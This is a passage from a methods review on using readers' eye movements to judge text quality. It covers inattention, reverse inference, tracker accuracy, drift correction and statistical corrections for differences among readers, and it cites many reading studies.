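| First fixation duration (ms) | 198 | 206 |
| Regressions between words | 3.17 | 3.16 |

Inattentive readers were 4% slower, an average difference of 421 ms. This difference was statistically significant, as were the differences in number of fixations and first fixation duration. But the standard deviation of attentive readers' reading times was 3,624 ms, more than eight times the average difference.

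Earlier studies, with 4 to 29 readers each, differed even on the direction of some effects. Of the five that Steindorf and Rummel reviewed, one found fewer fixations during mind wandering, one found more and three found no difference. In the longest of these studies, four people read the whole of *Sense and Sensibility*, and both first-pass and total times were longer when their minds had wandered. In a different kind of experiment, people pressed a key to bring up each word and went faster when they were not paying attention, so mind wandering can lengthen one measure of reading and shorten another.

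People can make long fixations even when there is nothing to understand. In some experiments, participants move their eyes over strings of the letter z as if they were reading, and their fixations are longer than in normal reading.

A more informative sign of inattention is a weaker response to the words themselves. Readers normally spend longer on rare words than on common ones, but three earlier studies found that this effect weakens when the mind wanders. Steindorf and Rummel compared five rare and five common words of similar length. The effect of rarity looked weaker during unrelated thoughts on every measure that normally shows it, but the change was significant only for the number of fixations.

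Dull writing may make readers inattentive, but inattention also has causes outside the text. The longer Steindorf and Rummel's participants had been reading, the more likely they were to be thinking about something else. Readers will therefore be inattentive more often during a text that is always presented last. Evaluators can prevent this by varying the order between readers.

### Reasoning backwards from a long look

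Poor writing can make people look longer, but it does not follow that a long look means poor writing. Psychologists call this mistake reverse inference. Bayes' rule shows how large it can be, because it turns the chance of a long look on a poor passage into the chance that a passage with a long look is poor:

P(poor given long look) = P(long look given poor) × P(poor) / P(long look)

Suppose that 30% of passages are poor, and that readers look longer at 50% of the poor passages and 30% of the good ones. Of 1,000 passages, 300 are poor and 150 of those get a longer look. The other 700 are good, and 210 of those get one. Of the 360 passages that get a longer look, 150 are poor, or about 42%. A longer look therefore raises the probability that a passage is poor from 30% to about 42%, but the passage is still more likely to be good.

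The strength of the evidence depends on how much more common long looks are on poor passages than on good ones. Here the ratio is 50% to 30%, or 1.67. Multiplying the odds that the passage is poor before the look (3 to 7) by this ratio gives the odds after it (5 to 7). For a long look to make a passage 80% likely to be poor, the odds would have to reach 4 to 1, which would require a ratio above 9.

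Measured ratios are much lower. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the rule flagged 39% of unknown words and about one in seven known words (calculated from their results). The ratio of these two rates is about 2.7, so a flag raised the chance that a word was unknown from 7% to 16%.

Figures from Steindorf and Rummel allow a rough estimate of how well a long look indicates inattention. Suppose reading times follow a bell curve, and call a look long if it would be among the slowest 30% for attentive readers. About 32% of inattentive readings would then count as long. Readers were inattentive in 26% of cases, leaving out thoughts that the text had prompted, and that share would rise only to 27% among long looks. The spread in these times includes differences among readers and sentences, so correcting for those would make a long look a somewhat better sign of inattention.

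The starting chance matters as much as the ratio, and it depends on the readers and the texts. Language learners meet many unknown words, so a long look is more likely to mean confusion in a learner than in a native speaker.

Combining several signs works better than relying on one. Suppose that readers also answer a question wrongly on 60% of the poor passages and 20% of the good ones, a ratio of 3. A long look followed by a wrong answer then multiplies the odds that the passage is poor by both ratios, giving odds of 15 to 7, or a 68% chance. This holds only if the two signs are independent among poor passages and among good ones. If the same tired readers both look longer and answer wrongly, the second sign adds less evidence.

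### Telling the causes apart

A useful first step is to separate first-pass time from rereading. Rare words lengthen every measure of time on a word. Mind wandering lengthened first fixations in the experiment with 107 readers but did not add regressions. Enjoyment shortened the first pass and added regressions. But these differences are small. If the average first-pass time is 218 ms, as in OneStop, one extra point of enjoyment shortens it by about 0.7 ms. Such a pattern shows up only in averages over many readers and words, so it cannot explain why one person looked longer at one paragraph.

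The number of regressions is hard to interpret by itself, because both trouble and enjoyment can increase it. Where they start and land should be more useful. If several readers of "The bank waved fees" jumped from "fees" back to "waved", that would suggest "waved" is the wrong word. If readers reread a whole passage after finishing it, they may have enjoyed it, and if they return to a claim after reading the evidence for it, they may be disputing it. The link between trouble and regressions is well supported. Van der Sluis and van den Broek cite research in which readers look back more when two sentences contradict each other. Inferring enjoyment or disagreement from where regressions land is conjecture.

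Readers normally spend longer on rare words, and an evaluator can use this effect to test attention. The illustrative equation for expected reading times added 4 ms for each bit of rarity. If an evaluator fits the same equation to a group of doubtful readings and the figure falls to 1 ms, the readers were probably not taking in the words. The test needs a lot of data. Even with 107 readers and ten chosen words, the effect was clearly weaker in only one measure, so an estimate from one person's reading of one paragraph would be mostly noise.

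A comprehension question helps show whether the reader overcame a difficulty or remained confused. It should be about the part of the text that the reader looked at longer, because a correct answer about another part doesn't show that the reader resolved that difficulty. A reader who guesses among four answers will be right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence of understanding. A wrong answer may also come from inattention. To check, the evaluator can ask readers what they were thinking about, as Steindorf and Rummel did, before asking the comprehension question.

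The most direct way to find out about a reader's interest or agreement is to ask. Eye movements alone don't separate interest from ease well. Van der Sluis and van den Broek built one statistical model to predict comprehensibility and another to predict interest. The models had 45 eye-movement features in common, and 38 of these shifted both predictions in the same direction. Readers should rate comprehensibility, interest and agreement separately, and the evaluator should then subtract each reader's own average rating, as Parker and colleagues did. In their results, people whose average enjoyment was one point higher took 9.4% longer over a description, about seven times the effect of a one-point difference within the same person. An evaluator who compared texts without subtracting these averages would confuse the slow reading of generous raters with an effect of enjoyable writing.

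The strongest evidence comes from changing one cause while keeping the others the same. *Interest-based text preference moderates the effect of text difficulty on engagement* describes an experiment that varied interest and difficulty independently. Participants ranked four titles on research methods by how much they wanted to read the texts. Each person then studied four texts, one for each combination of preferred or not preferred and easy or difficult, while the researchers recorded reading time and mind wandering. This design lets researchers estimate the effect of interest on reading time at each level of difficulty.

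Experimenters who try to change a cause need to check that they changed it. In *Intrinsic Interest and Learning*, Kitzis put the same sentences into a personal version and a dry, textbook version of eight paragraphs, and 15 students read one version of each. Viewing time was unrelated to interest. But the students did not rate the personal versions as more interesting, so comparing the versions could not show how interest affects viewing time. Steindorf and Rummel had a similar problem when they tried to reduce mind wandering by telling half their participants to expect a difficult test. Those participants did expect one, but their minds wandered as often as the other participants' did.

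In the table below, "established" means that experiments support a pattern on average. An established pattern may not be enough to identify the cause of a single look.

| Cause | Expected pattern | State of the evidence | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty that the reader overcomes | Longer first-pass and total times on hard words, some regressions, correct answers | Established | A question about the difficult part, or a simpler version with the same content |
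| Confusion that remains | More long looks at unknown words | Established, but a weak sign | Readers mark what they did not understand |
| | Repeated rereading, or giving up and moving on quickly, then wrong answers | Conjecture | A question about the same part, after checking that the reader was paying attention |
| Interest | Shorter first pass, more regressions | Preliminary, mainly from one exploratory study | Ratings of interest, compared within each reader and at equal comprehensibility |
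| | Longer or shorter total time | Results conflict | Interest and difficulty varied independently |
| Disagreement | Longer time to judge an argument | Established | Opposing arguments given to readers on both sides |
| | Normal first pass, then rereading of the disputed claim | Conjecture | The same experiment with eye tracking |
| Inattention | Slightly longer reading times | Results conflict | A question about what the reader was thinking |
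| | Weaker effect of rare words | Established, but hard to detect in one reader | The effect of rarity, estimated over many readings |

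## Recording the eyes accurately enough

The signs that distinguish one cause of a long look from another are small, such as a few milliseconds on a first fixation or a regression that lands on one word rather than its neighbour. Recording errors can easily be that large. Software adds error at each step as it converts the camera's images into screen positions, groups the positions into fixations, and assigns each fixation to a line and a word.

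### Sampling rate

A tracker running at 1000 hertz (Hz) measures the eye's position every millisecond (ms). One running at 60 Hz measures it every 16.7 ms, so it can time a fixation only in steps of that size. It will record a 225 ms fixation as 13 steps (217 ms) half the time and 14 steps (233 ms) the other half. In OneStop, simplified wording saved native speakers 12 ms per word, which is less than one step.

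Averaging removes much of this error, since the mean of 217 and 233 is 225. *How low can you go?* (Angele, Ozkan and colleagues, 2025) tested how far averaging helps. In the study, 32 Spanish students read 400 sentences, each containing either a common word or a rarer one. A laboratory tracker recorded every student at four rates from 250 to 2000 Hz, and the researchers then thinned the data to imitate trackers running at 125, 50 and 31 Hz. With about 1,600 observations for each kind of word, rarer words had longer first-pass and total reading times at every rate. The effect on first fixation duration was only about 3 to 10 ms, and it did not show up consistently at 250 Hz or below. With four times as much data, it showed up at 125 and 50 Hz, but still not reliably at 31 Hz.

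Averaging does not remove every effect of a low sampling rate. When the researchers thinned the full set of recordings to 125 Hz, the average total reading time for common words was 457 ms, but at 31 Hz it was 386 ms. That 71 ms drop is larger than the difference between common and rarer words, which was 60 to 64 ms. The difference remained because the times for both kinds of word fell by similar amounts. An evaluator can therefore compare two texts recorded at the same low rate, but not one text recorded at 31 Hz with another recorded at 125 Hz.

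### Calibration and spatial accuracy

Before reading, the participant looks at dots in known positions so that the software can learn to convert pictures of the eye into places on the screen. A second set of dots, the validation, shows how far off the result is. Accuracy refers to the distance between the recorded and the true position. Precision refers to how much the recorded position jitters while the eye is still. Researchers give both in degrees of visual angle, which convert to distances on the screen:

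error on screen = viewing distance × tan(error in degrees)

At a viewing distance of 66 cm, an error of one degree is 66 × 0.01746 = 1.15 cm. In single-spaced 10-point type at its printed size, letters are about 0.18 cm wide and lines about 0.42 cm apart, so one degree covers about six letters or nearly three lines. That helps explain the misplaced gaze in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

If software assigns each fixation to the nearest line, the assignment will be wrong whenever the vertical error exceeds half the line spacing. At a viewing distance of 66 cm, lines need to be at least 2.3 cm apart to allow for an error of one degree, or 1.15 cm apart for half a degree.

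Measured errors vary widely between devices. The table includes wearable trackers from a study of eye contact between two people, described in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* (Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues, 2026). The figures for the EyeLink 1000 and the Pupil Labs glasses come from a 2019 comparison that Angele and colleagues cite.

| Equipment | Average error | Equivalent at 66 cm |
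|---|---|---|
| EyeLink Portable Duo, head on a chin rest | 0.47° | 0.54 cm |
| EyeLink 1000, head free | 0.57° | 0.66 cm |
| Pupil Labs glasses | 0.82° | 0.94 cm |
| Wearable trackers, two people facing each other | 1.73–3.37° | 2.0–3.9 cm |

Cheaper desk trackers run at 60 to 250 Hz, and most webcams at 30 or 60 Hz. Angele and colleagues expect affordable trackers to be less accurate than laboratory ones. In 2025, they knew of almost no webcam studies of sentence reading. Hienert, Krämer and colleagues (*EyeLiveMetrics*, 2024) consider the webcam program WebGazer unsuitable for work that needs high accuracy.

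Accuracy depends on the room, the task and the participant as well as the tracker, so a specification sheet is not enough. Evaluators should run a validation with their own readers, in the part of the screen where the text will appear. The screen should be as bright during calibration as during reading, because camera-based trackers can record a change in pupil size as an eye movement. *The impact of the pupil size artifact on pupil-based eye-tracking data* also recommends a bright background, which keeps pupils small.

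### Deciding what counts as a fixation

Most software finds the saccades first and treats the pauses between them as fixations. A common rule counts any movement faster than 30 degrees per second as a saccade. A typical reading saccade covers about two degrees in 30 ms, or 67 degrees per second, which is well above the threshold. But jitter in the recording can exceed it too. At 60 Hz, a false jump of half a degree between two samples looks like a movement of 0.5 × 60 = 30 degrees per second, so the software can mistake any larger jump for a saccade and split a fixation in two. Raising the threshold prevents some of these splits but makes the software miss small saccades and merge neighbouring fixations.

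Suppose a reader looks at "waived" for 260 ms and the recorded position jumps slightly after 70 ms. The result depends on the threshold and on whether the analyst discards fixations shorter than 80 ms, as many do:

| Rule | First fixation (ms) | First pass (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold, no split | 260 | 260 |
| Low threshold, short fixations kept | 70 | 260 |
| Low threshold, short fixations discarded | 190 | 190 |

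Angele and colleagues used the tracker's standard thresholds at all four recording rates, but their results show the effects of over-sensitive detection. The software found 3,000 fixations shorter than 80 ms at 2000 Hz, compared with 1,431 at 1000 Hz. The researchers suspect that it was splitting longer fixations. They merged some of the short fixations into neighbouring ones and discarded the rest. Average total reading time on common words was 437 ms at 2000 Hz and 467 ms at 1000 Hz, although the same people were reading similar sentences.

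Differences in data quality can also look like differences between people. Niehorster and colleagues give the example of a study in which fixations become shorter as children get older. Recordings of infants are noisier and have more gaps, so the change could come from the recordings rather than the children. An evaluator who compares groups of readers, or sites with different trackers, should check that precision and data loss are similar. Repeating the analysis with a higher and a lower threshold would also show whether the ranking of the texts changes.

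### Drift onto the wrong line

Calibration worsens as a person reads. Small head movements and changes in pupil size shift the recorded fixations above or below the line the person is looking at. Researchers call this vertical drift. Checking the calibration between passages does not solve the problem, because the drift can differ across the screen. In *EMTeC*, a collection of eye movements on machine-generated texts, one reader's recorded fixations drifted upwards in one part of the screen and downwards in another.

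*Algorithms for the automated correction of vertical drift in eye-tracking data* (Carr, Pescuma and colleagues, 2021) compared ten ways of assigning fixations to lines. It used 48 recordings of adults and children reading passages of 10 to 13 lines, made with a laboratory tracker at 1000 Hz. Two of the researchers assigned the fixations by hand to provide the correct answers. Choosing the nearest line, which amounts to no correction, was right for 92% of fixations in the median recording. The best method, called warp, was right for 97.3%. This was close to the maximum possible, because the researchers had discarded 2.5% of fixations by hand and counted those as errors for every method.

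Warp matches the sequence of fixations to the sequence of words by finding the pairing with the smallest total distance. This makes it resistant to drift, but it relies on people reading each line once and in order. When a reader returns to an earlier line, warp may assign the rereading to the wrong place. Evaluators often need accurate records of rereading to trace confusion or disagreement, so the method with the best overall score may be a poor choice for that purpose.

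Medians also don't show when a method fails badly on a single recording. One method raised the share of correct assignments in one recording from 19% to 96%, but another method lowered it in a different recording from 88% to 7%. Researchers should check plots of the corrected fixations before using them.

A newer method allows for rereading. Kaltenberger, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sure About That Line?*, calculate a probability for each line from two things: how far the fixation is from it, and how likely the reader is to have moved there. By default, the method gives an 85% chance of staying on the same line, 10% of moving to the next and 3% of going back one. A long leftward jump makes the next line much more likely. If no line is probable enough, the method leaves the fixation where it is. These are median results when it processes ten fixations at a time:

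| Recordings | Nearest line | Confidence-based method |
|---|---|---|
| The 48 recordings from Carr and colleagues | 93.5% | 97.8% |
| 648 recordings of adults from MECO | 86.7% | 91.5% |
| The 48 recordings, degraded to resemble webcam data | 67.4% | 78.5% |

The MECO result is the fairest test because the researchers had tuned the method on the 48 recordings. For the last row, they simulated a webcam by rounding the times to 30 Hz steps, removing very short fixations and adding vertical errors, so results with a real webcam could be better or worse. The method's confidence values are not yet reliable as probabilities, and it performs poorly when drift is severe.

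*Dual input stream transformer for vertical drift correction in eye-tracking reading data* (2023) gives a higher figure for its neural network, 99.63% on the 48 recordings. The network learned from recordings with known line assignments, and the test excluded fixations that were not part of reading.

All these scores are based on the assumption that human corrections are right. To test how accurately people correct recordings, Al Madi (2025) generated artificial ones, added distortions and asked 14 students to undo them (*On the Validity and Benefit of Manual and Automated Drift Correction*). Experts put 92% of fixations back on the right line and novices 78%, while the algorithms ranged from 67% to 84%. The expert figure is somewhat inflated, because Al Madi classed people as experts partly for scoring above 90%. In *Combining automation and expertise*, Al Madi, Torra and colleagues (2025)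 found that people working with an algorithm were 44% faster than people correcting by hand, and just as accurate.

Errors of this kind make real effects look smaller. If misplaced fixations land on common and rare words at random, the measured difference between the two is the true difference multiplied by the share of fixations assigned correctly. With 67.4% correct, a true difference of 30 ms becomes about 20 ms, and detecting it takes about 1/0.674² = 2.2 times as many observations. The total time on a paragraph hardly changes, because most misplaced fixations stay inside it.

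### Assigning fixations to words

Once a fixation is matched to a line, software assigns it to the word whose box it falls in. Researchers usually leave horizontal errors uncorrected. In the experiment by Angele and colleagues, each letter was 0.34 degrees wide, so half a degree was about 1.5 letters. If fixations fell evenly along a line of five-letter words separated by spaces, a horizontal error of 1.5 letters would assign 1.5/6, or a quarter, of them to the wrong word, and an error of one degree would misplace about half. The true share is probably lower, because readers tend to aim for the middle of a word and the error is rarely all horizontal.

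Programs also need a rule for fixations on the spaces between words. Hienert and colleagues worked out that the commercial program Tobii Pro Lab assigns a third of each space to the word before it and two thirds to the word after. They copied this rule in a browser plugin that assigns gaze to words on live web pages. When they ran one reader's raw data through both programs, the measures correlated at 0.96 or higher and differed by less than 6 ms on average. This shows that the programs calculate the measures in the same way, but both would be wrong if the tracker had recorded the gaze in the wrong place.

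Words on a web page can move when menus open or new content loads, so a copy of the page saved at the start may not match what the reader saw later. The plugin avoids this by assigning gaze to words while the person reads.

### Discarding bad data

Analysts throw out fixations that are implausibly short or long, or too close to a blink. Angele and colleagues set the limits at 80 and 800 ms and removed fixations within 100 ms of a blink. These removals and the merging of short fixations affected 8 to 11% of the recorded fixations. They also removed total reading times above 2,000 ms on a single word.

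Limits like these remove recording faults, but they can also remove signs that a reader is struggling. Someone who finds a word difficult may spend more than two seconds on it, so the limits could exclude more long times from a confusing text than from a clear one. Evaluators should set the limits before they see the results and count the exclusions for each text separately.

### What each kind of equipment can support

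For a 30 ms effect on first-pass or total reading time, Angele and colleagues recommend 1,600 observations of each kind of word with an accurate tracker at 1000 Hz. With an inaccurate tracker at 125 Hz or less, they recommend 6,400, which requires 128 readers if the texts contain 50 words of each kind. They advise against using first fixation duration with inaccurate trackers. The 6,400 is a rule of thumb, because the slower trackers they simulated had the same spatial accuracy as the laboratory tracker.

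The following table is a judgement based on these recommendations and on the error figures above.

| Equipment | Single words | Lines | Paragraphs | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tracker, 1000 Hz | Yes, as averages over many readings | Yes, after drift correction | Yes | Yes |
| Desk tracker, 60 Hz | First-pass and total times only, with large type and thousands of observations | With wide line spacing | Yes | Yes |
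| Webcam, 30 Hz | Not established | Only if validation shows an error below half the line spacing | If they are well separated | Yes |

For a whole answer, a webcam's main advantage over browser timing is that it can show when the reader looked away.

### What a study should report

Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)*, list twelve items that every eye-tracking study should report. They cite as their foundation a review that the journal has since retracted, as Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues (2024), in *Retraction Note*, record. The checklist itself still stands, and its authors chose the items by discussion and vote. For studies of reading, the most useful information is:

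- the tracker's model, software version and sampling rate
- the distance to the screen, the lighting, and whether anything held the head still
- the calibration method, the average validation error and the limit for accepting a calibration
- the precision and the percentage of samples lost
- the rule for detecting fixations, with all its thresholds.

Texts of several lines call for three further items that are not on the checklist:

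- the letter width and line spacing, in degrees
- the method of assigning fixations to lines, and how many fixations it moved
- the number of fixations, trials and readers excluded, for each text.

Many studies don't report all of this. Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, reviewed 23 studies that compared responses to AI-generated and other material, and found recurring gaps in how they reported their eye tracking. Without the validation error and the line spacing, readers can't tell whether the tracker was accurate enough to distinguish one line from the next.

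## Allowing for differences among readers

Two people can take very different times to read the same text, even when the tracker records both of them perfectly. Staub (2021), in *How reliable are individual differences in eye movements in reading?*, analysed two experiments in which 80 and 92 students at an American university read 160 sentences, each with one target word. The slowest students' average first-pass time on the target words was about twice that of the fastest students. The share of target words that students skipped ranged from almost none to more than half, and how often they made a regression from a target word ranged from almost never to 40% of the time.

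These habits are only loosely connected. Students who skipped more words had somewhat shorter fixations (correlations of −0.20 to −0.41), but fixation length was almost unrelated to how often students looked back at earlier text (regressions). Correcting for reading speed therefore does not correct for differences in how often readers look back.

### How much of the variation belongs to the reader

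Kim, Little and colleagues (2022), in *Developmental trajectories of eye movements in oral and silent reading*, followed 363 American children from the start of Grade 1 to the end of Grade 3. Twice a year, each child read three passages. The researchers averaged each eye-movement measure for each child on each passage, then estimated how much of the variation in those averages came from differences among children, passages and schools, and how much was left unexplained. In silent reading, differences among children accounted for more than 60% of the variation, and differences among passages for less than 5%, in every measure except where in a word the eye first landed.

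The passages' share was small partly because the researchers had chosen passages of similar difficulty. Texts that differ more in quality should have a larger share. Even so, an evaluator who gives each text to a different group of readers could easily mistake a difference between the groups for a difference between the texts.

The shares are very different for single words. Haller, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Replicate Me if You Can*, recorded 131 German speakers in two sessions about a week apart, and modelled the logarithm of the time on each word. For total reading time in the first session, the standard deviation among readers was 0.17, which means that a reader one standard deviation slower than average spent about 19% longer on each word. The variation that neither the reader nor the properties of the word explained had a standard deviation of 0.50. Squaring these figures gives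 the reader's share of the two together:

0.17² / (0.17² + 0.50²) = 10%

If the unexplained variation is independent from word to word, averaging over 100 words divides its variance by 100, and the share of variance due to differences among readers rises to 92%. A longer text therefore gives a more precise measure of how fast someone reads, but it does not remove the differences among readers.

### Slower overall, or affected differently?

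Suppose a fast reader spends 200 ms on a common word and 230 ms on a rare one, while a slow reader spends 400 and 460 ms. The slow reader's increase is twice as large in milliseconds, but both readers take 15% longer on the rare word, so they differ only in speed. If the slow reader instead spent 520 ms on the rare word, the increase would be 30%, and the word's rarity would have affected the two readers differently. Taking logarithms of the times turns equal percentage increases into equal differences, so if an effect still differs between groups of readers on the log scale, a general slowdown does not fully explain it.

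Hawelka, Schuster and colleagues (2015), in *On forward inferences of fast and slow readers*, found both kinds of difference among 67 readers of German. The 35 fast readers averaged 303 words per minute and the 32 slow readers 138. The fast readers skipped 30% of words and the slow readers 13%, and the slow readers' first-pass times were more than 160 ms longer per word. Both groups skipped predictable words more often, by a similar margin. But the time slow readers spent on a word fell more steeply as the word became more predictable, most of all among the slowest. Fast readers looked longer at a word when the *next* word was predictable, an effect that was weaker in slow readers. The researchers take this as a sign that the fast readers were already predicting the next word.

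These slow readers had struggled with reading since they started school, though not all of them had a dyslexia diagnosis. Very slow reading is the main symptom of dyslexia in languages with regular spelling, such as German. They still answered 23.2 of 24 simple comprehension questions correctly on average, compared with 23.6 for the fast readers, so their long reading times did not mean they had failed to understand. Many of their errors came from one sentence, which asked someone to read out the "Angaben" (specifications). Twelve slow readers remembered this word as "Aufgaben" (instructions), which looks similar and fits the sentence. According to research summarised by Yan and Pan (2023) in *Joint effects of individual reading skills and word properties*, the eyes of people with dyslexia also tend to land nearer the beginning of a word.

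Children become faster as they learn to read. Kim and colleagues followed children from the start of Grade 1 to the end of Grade 3. In silent reading, the children's average first fixation fell from 351 ms to 262 ms, slightly above the adult average. Their number of fixations per word fell from 2.56 to 1.72, although the passages became longer and were written for higher grades. Beginning readers of English also take in less of the line at a time, using about 11 characters to the right of the point they are looking at. This is three or four fewer than adults use, so they get less of a preview of the next word.

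L2 readers are slower than L1 readers, and word properties affect them more. Norkina and colleagues compared native readers of Russian with Chinese learners who had studied the language for four years on average. Long words and rare words slowed the learners' first pass more, even when reading times were log-transformed. Only the native readers were more likely to skip a word when it was predictable. Differences like these may help explain why simplifying the OneStop paragraphs saved L2 readers more time than it saved native speakers.

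Experts and novices in a subject probably differ in a similar way. A pharmacist sees the word "diuretics" far more often than most people do, but a general frequency list gives it one frequency for everyone. *PoTeC* (2024), a collection of eye movements recorded as people read German, includes both experts and novices. A fair comparison needs readers from at least two fields, all reading texts from each field. Biologists may read every text more slowly than physicists, but only knowledge of the subject should make them relatively faster on the biology texts.

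### Reliability

Reliability is the share of variation in a measure that would recur if the measurement were repeated. Staub estimated it by correlating students' averages on half of the sentences with their averages on the other half. Haller and colleagues compared two sessions in which people read different texts. In the table, an "effect" is how much a property of the words changed one person's first-pass time.

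| Measure of a reader | Staub, direct correlation | Staub, model estimate | Haller and colleagues, model estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first-pass time | at least 0.83 | – | 0.73 |
| Share of words skipped | at least 0.83 | – | 0.77 |
| Share of words with a regression | 0.75–0.76 | – | 0.86 |
| Effect of word length | – | – | 0.76 |
| Effect of word frequency | 0.35–0.36 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.67 |
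| Effect of predictability | 0.14–0.31 | 0.40–0.44 | 0.25 |

A person's reading speed and habits are therefore stable across sessions, as is the effect of word length on their reading, but the effect of predictability varies. Someone who slows down a lot at unexpected words in one session may slow down only a little in the next.

The predictability effect can appear in experiment after experiment and still be a poor measure of differences among readers. An effect is easy to detect in a group when everyone shows it to about the same degree, but then people differ little in it. Psychologists call this the reliability paradox. In Staub's experiments, rare words added about 35 ms to first-pass time on average. If no one truly reads rare words faster, and the true effects are spread evenly around the average, they can only range from 0 to about 70 ms. The measured effects ranged much more widely,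 so much of their spread was noise.

Staub's higher model estimates for word frequency, 0.68 and 0.75, fell to 0.39 and 0.44 when he used logarithms. Slower readers lose more milliseconds on rare words, so the original estimates may partly reflect stable differences in reading speed rather than in sensitivity to rare words. Carter and Luke had reported in 2018 that the effects of frequency and predictability on first-pass time were both fairly reliable, at above 0.6. Staub points out that they used natural texts, in which common words also tend to be short and predictable, and tested each property in a separate model. Each effect they reported therefore combined the effects of frequency, length and predictability.

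The figures above describe how reliably the measures rank readers. An evaluator wants to rank texts, and so needs to know how closely the orderings from different readers' data would agree. A noisy eye tracker makes both rankings less reliable. Stable differences in reading speed between readers make the ranking of readers more reliable, but can make the ranking of texts less reliable because they add variation unrelated to the texts.

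The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k readers when one reader's score has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one reader's score for a text has a reliability of 0.2, the formula gives 3.2 / (1 + 3) = 0.8 for 16 readers. The first few readers help the most. Four readers bring the reliability to 0.5, but going from 0.8 to 0.9 takes another 20. The formula also applies to adding sentences. For example, Staub's frequency effect had a correlation of 0.35 between two halves of the experiment, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.52 for the whole.

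Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker, which psychologists call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose the true correlation between a reading measure and judged quality is 0.4, but the reading measure has a reliability of 0.5 and the judgements 0.6. The observed correlation will be about 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.22. An evaluator would need about 160 texts to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 46 for a correlation of 0.4.

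The formula also helps in judging other people's results. With these reliabilities, even a perfect true relationship would give an observed correlation of only about 0.55. If a study with measures like these reports 0.7, chance has probably inflated the result, or the researchers tried many measures and reported the best.

### Four ways to correct for the reader

**Scoring readers against themselves.** The simplest correction subtracts each reader's average from that reader's times. Suppose that 80% of the variation in one reader's score on one text comes from the reader, 2% from the text and 18% from neither, which would fit the results for children. If different people read each text, one uncorrected score has a reliability of 0.02, and reaching 0.8 takes 196 readers per text. Subtracting each reader's average removes the 80%, so the text's share of the remaining variation is 2 / (2 + 18)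 = 0.10, and 36 readers per text are enough. This assumes that each reader reads enough texts to give an accurate average. If everyone reads every text, the readers' averages cancel out of the comparison even without the correction.

Subtracting each reader's average still gives slow readers too much influence. Suppose a fast reader averages 200 ms per word on one text and 220 on another, and a slow reader averages 400 and 440. The fast reader's times deviate from their average by 10 ms and the slow reader's by 20 ms, although both spent 10% longer on the second text. Taking logarithms of the times before subtracting gives the two readers equal weight. But logarithms also compress the longest times, which contain part of the effect of rare words, so an evaluator should check that the texts rank in the same order with and without them.

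Each reader's average must come from the same task as the scores it is subtracted from. Haller and colleagues also had 60 people press a key to bring up each word, and the readers' speed in that task correlated at only 0.37 with their total reading times in normal reading. The texts behind each average must be comparable too. If one person reads five poor texts and another reads five good ones, subtracting each person's average makes both sets of scores average zero, which removes the difference in quality.

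**Mixed-effects models.** A mixed-effects model estimates readers and texts together:

log time = overall average + reader's offset + text's offset + (b + reader's adjustment) × word property + remainder

The reader's offset represents their general speed, and the adjustment allows a word property, such as rarity, to affect some readers more than others. The model can handle readers who saw different texts, as long as those texts overlap enough. It also pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. With the spreads Haller and colleagues found, it would keep about 54% of a reader's measured deviation from average speed after ten words and 92% after 100.

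This caution can hide unusual cases. A few L2 readers in a study of mostly L1 readers will look more typical than they are, and so will an unusually good or bad text that few people read. The personal adjustments are also hard to estimate. In Staub's first experiment, the 95% interval for the reliability of the frequency effect on first-pass time ran from 0.06 to 0.97. Staub recommends checking whether adding the adjustments clearly improves the fit before explaining why readers differ. A more elaborate model does not always help either. *Do modeling choices matter for the reliability of individual difference measures* compares models on four datasets from the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The type of model had no consistent effect on the ratio of real differences among people to noise.

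**Averaging over readers.** Averaging requires no model, and it works even when one reader's score is mostly noise. If a single reader's score has a reliability of 0.05, the average over 100 readers has a reliability of 0.84. But an average can hide opposite reactions. Suppose L1 readers spend 10 ms less per word on text A than on text B, while L2 readers spend 10 ms more. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the average difference is zero. In a sample that is 80% L1 readers, A is 6 ms per word faster on average. The result then depends on whom the evaluator recruited, and recruiting more people in the same proportions will not change that.

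**Separate models by group.** Fitting one model to L1 readers and another to L2 readers shows such differences, but it leaves less data for each model, and the labels can be crude. Among the learners of Russian, long words slowed the first pass less in those who had studied the language for longer. Yan and Pan found differences even between Beijing schoolchildren two years apart. Skill at dividing a string of characters into words predicted fixation durations in Grade 3, while the speed of naming digits predicted them in Grade 5. Hawelka and colleagues got two distinct groups partly by leaving out everyone who read between 180 and 250 words per minute, which an evaluator usually can't do. It is often better to measure proficiency and let the effect of each word property vary with it.

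These corrections can be combined. When everyone reads several comparable texts, a good start is to take logarithms of the measurements, score readers against themselves, and average the results separately for each intended audience. A mixed-effects model is more useful when readers saw different texts or many measurements are missing.

### Applying a measure to other readers

None of these corrections makes a measure learned from one population valid for another. Suppose the illustrative equation for expected reading times, which adds 4 ms for each bit of a word's rarity, came from native speakers. If learners need 8 ms per bit, the equation will underestimate their times by 4 ms per bit. The words in the easy sentence about "this drug" had an average rarity of 9 bits, and those in the hard sentence about thiazide diuretics had 17, so the learners' unexplained time would be too high by 36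 ms per word for the easy sentence and 68 ms for the hard one. Scoring the learners against themselves would remove the part common to both sentences, but the hard sentence's unexplained time would still be 32 ms per word too high compared with the easy one's.

Reading measures also differ between languages. In MECO project figures cited by Norkina and colleagues, differences among 13 languages accounted for 46% of the variation in skipping and 16% of the variation in first-pass time. Readers skipped about 6% of words in Finnish, where words are long, and 29% in Korean, where they are short. A skipping rate that is unusually low for English could be normal for Finnish.

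The clearest example of biased transfer comes from research that scores readers rather than texts. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (Frenkel, Falah and colleagues, 2026) tested a measure called EyeScore on 1,265 people reading English as a second language. EyeScore represents each reader as a list of features, such as average fixation times or how strongly word length, frequency and surprisal affect those times. The score is the similarity between that list and the average list for native speakers. In the larger of the two datasets, the best versions of EyeScore had a correlation of 0.54 with a vocabulary test, compared with 0.48 for reading speed alone. The scores were also more reliable than those of standard language tests.

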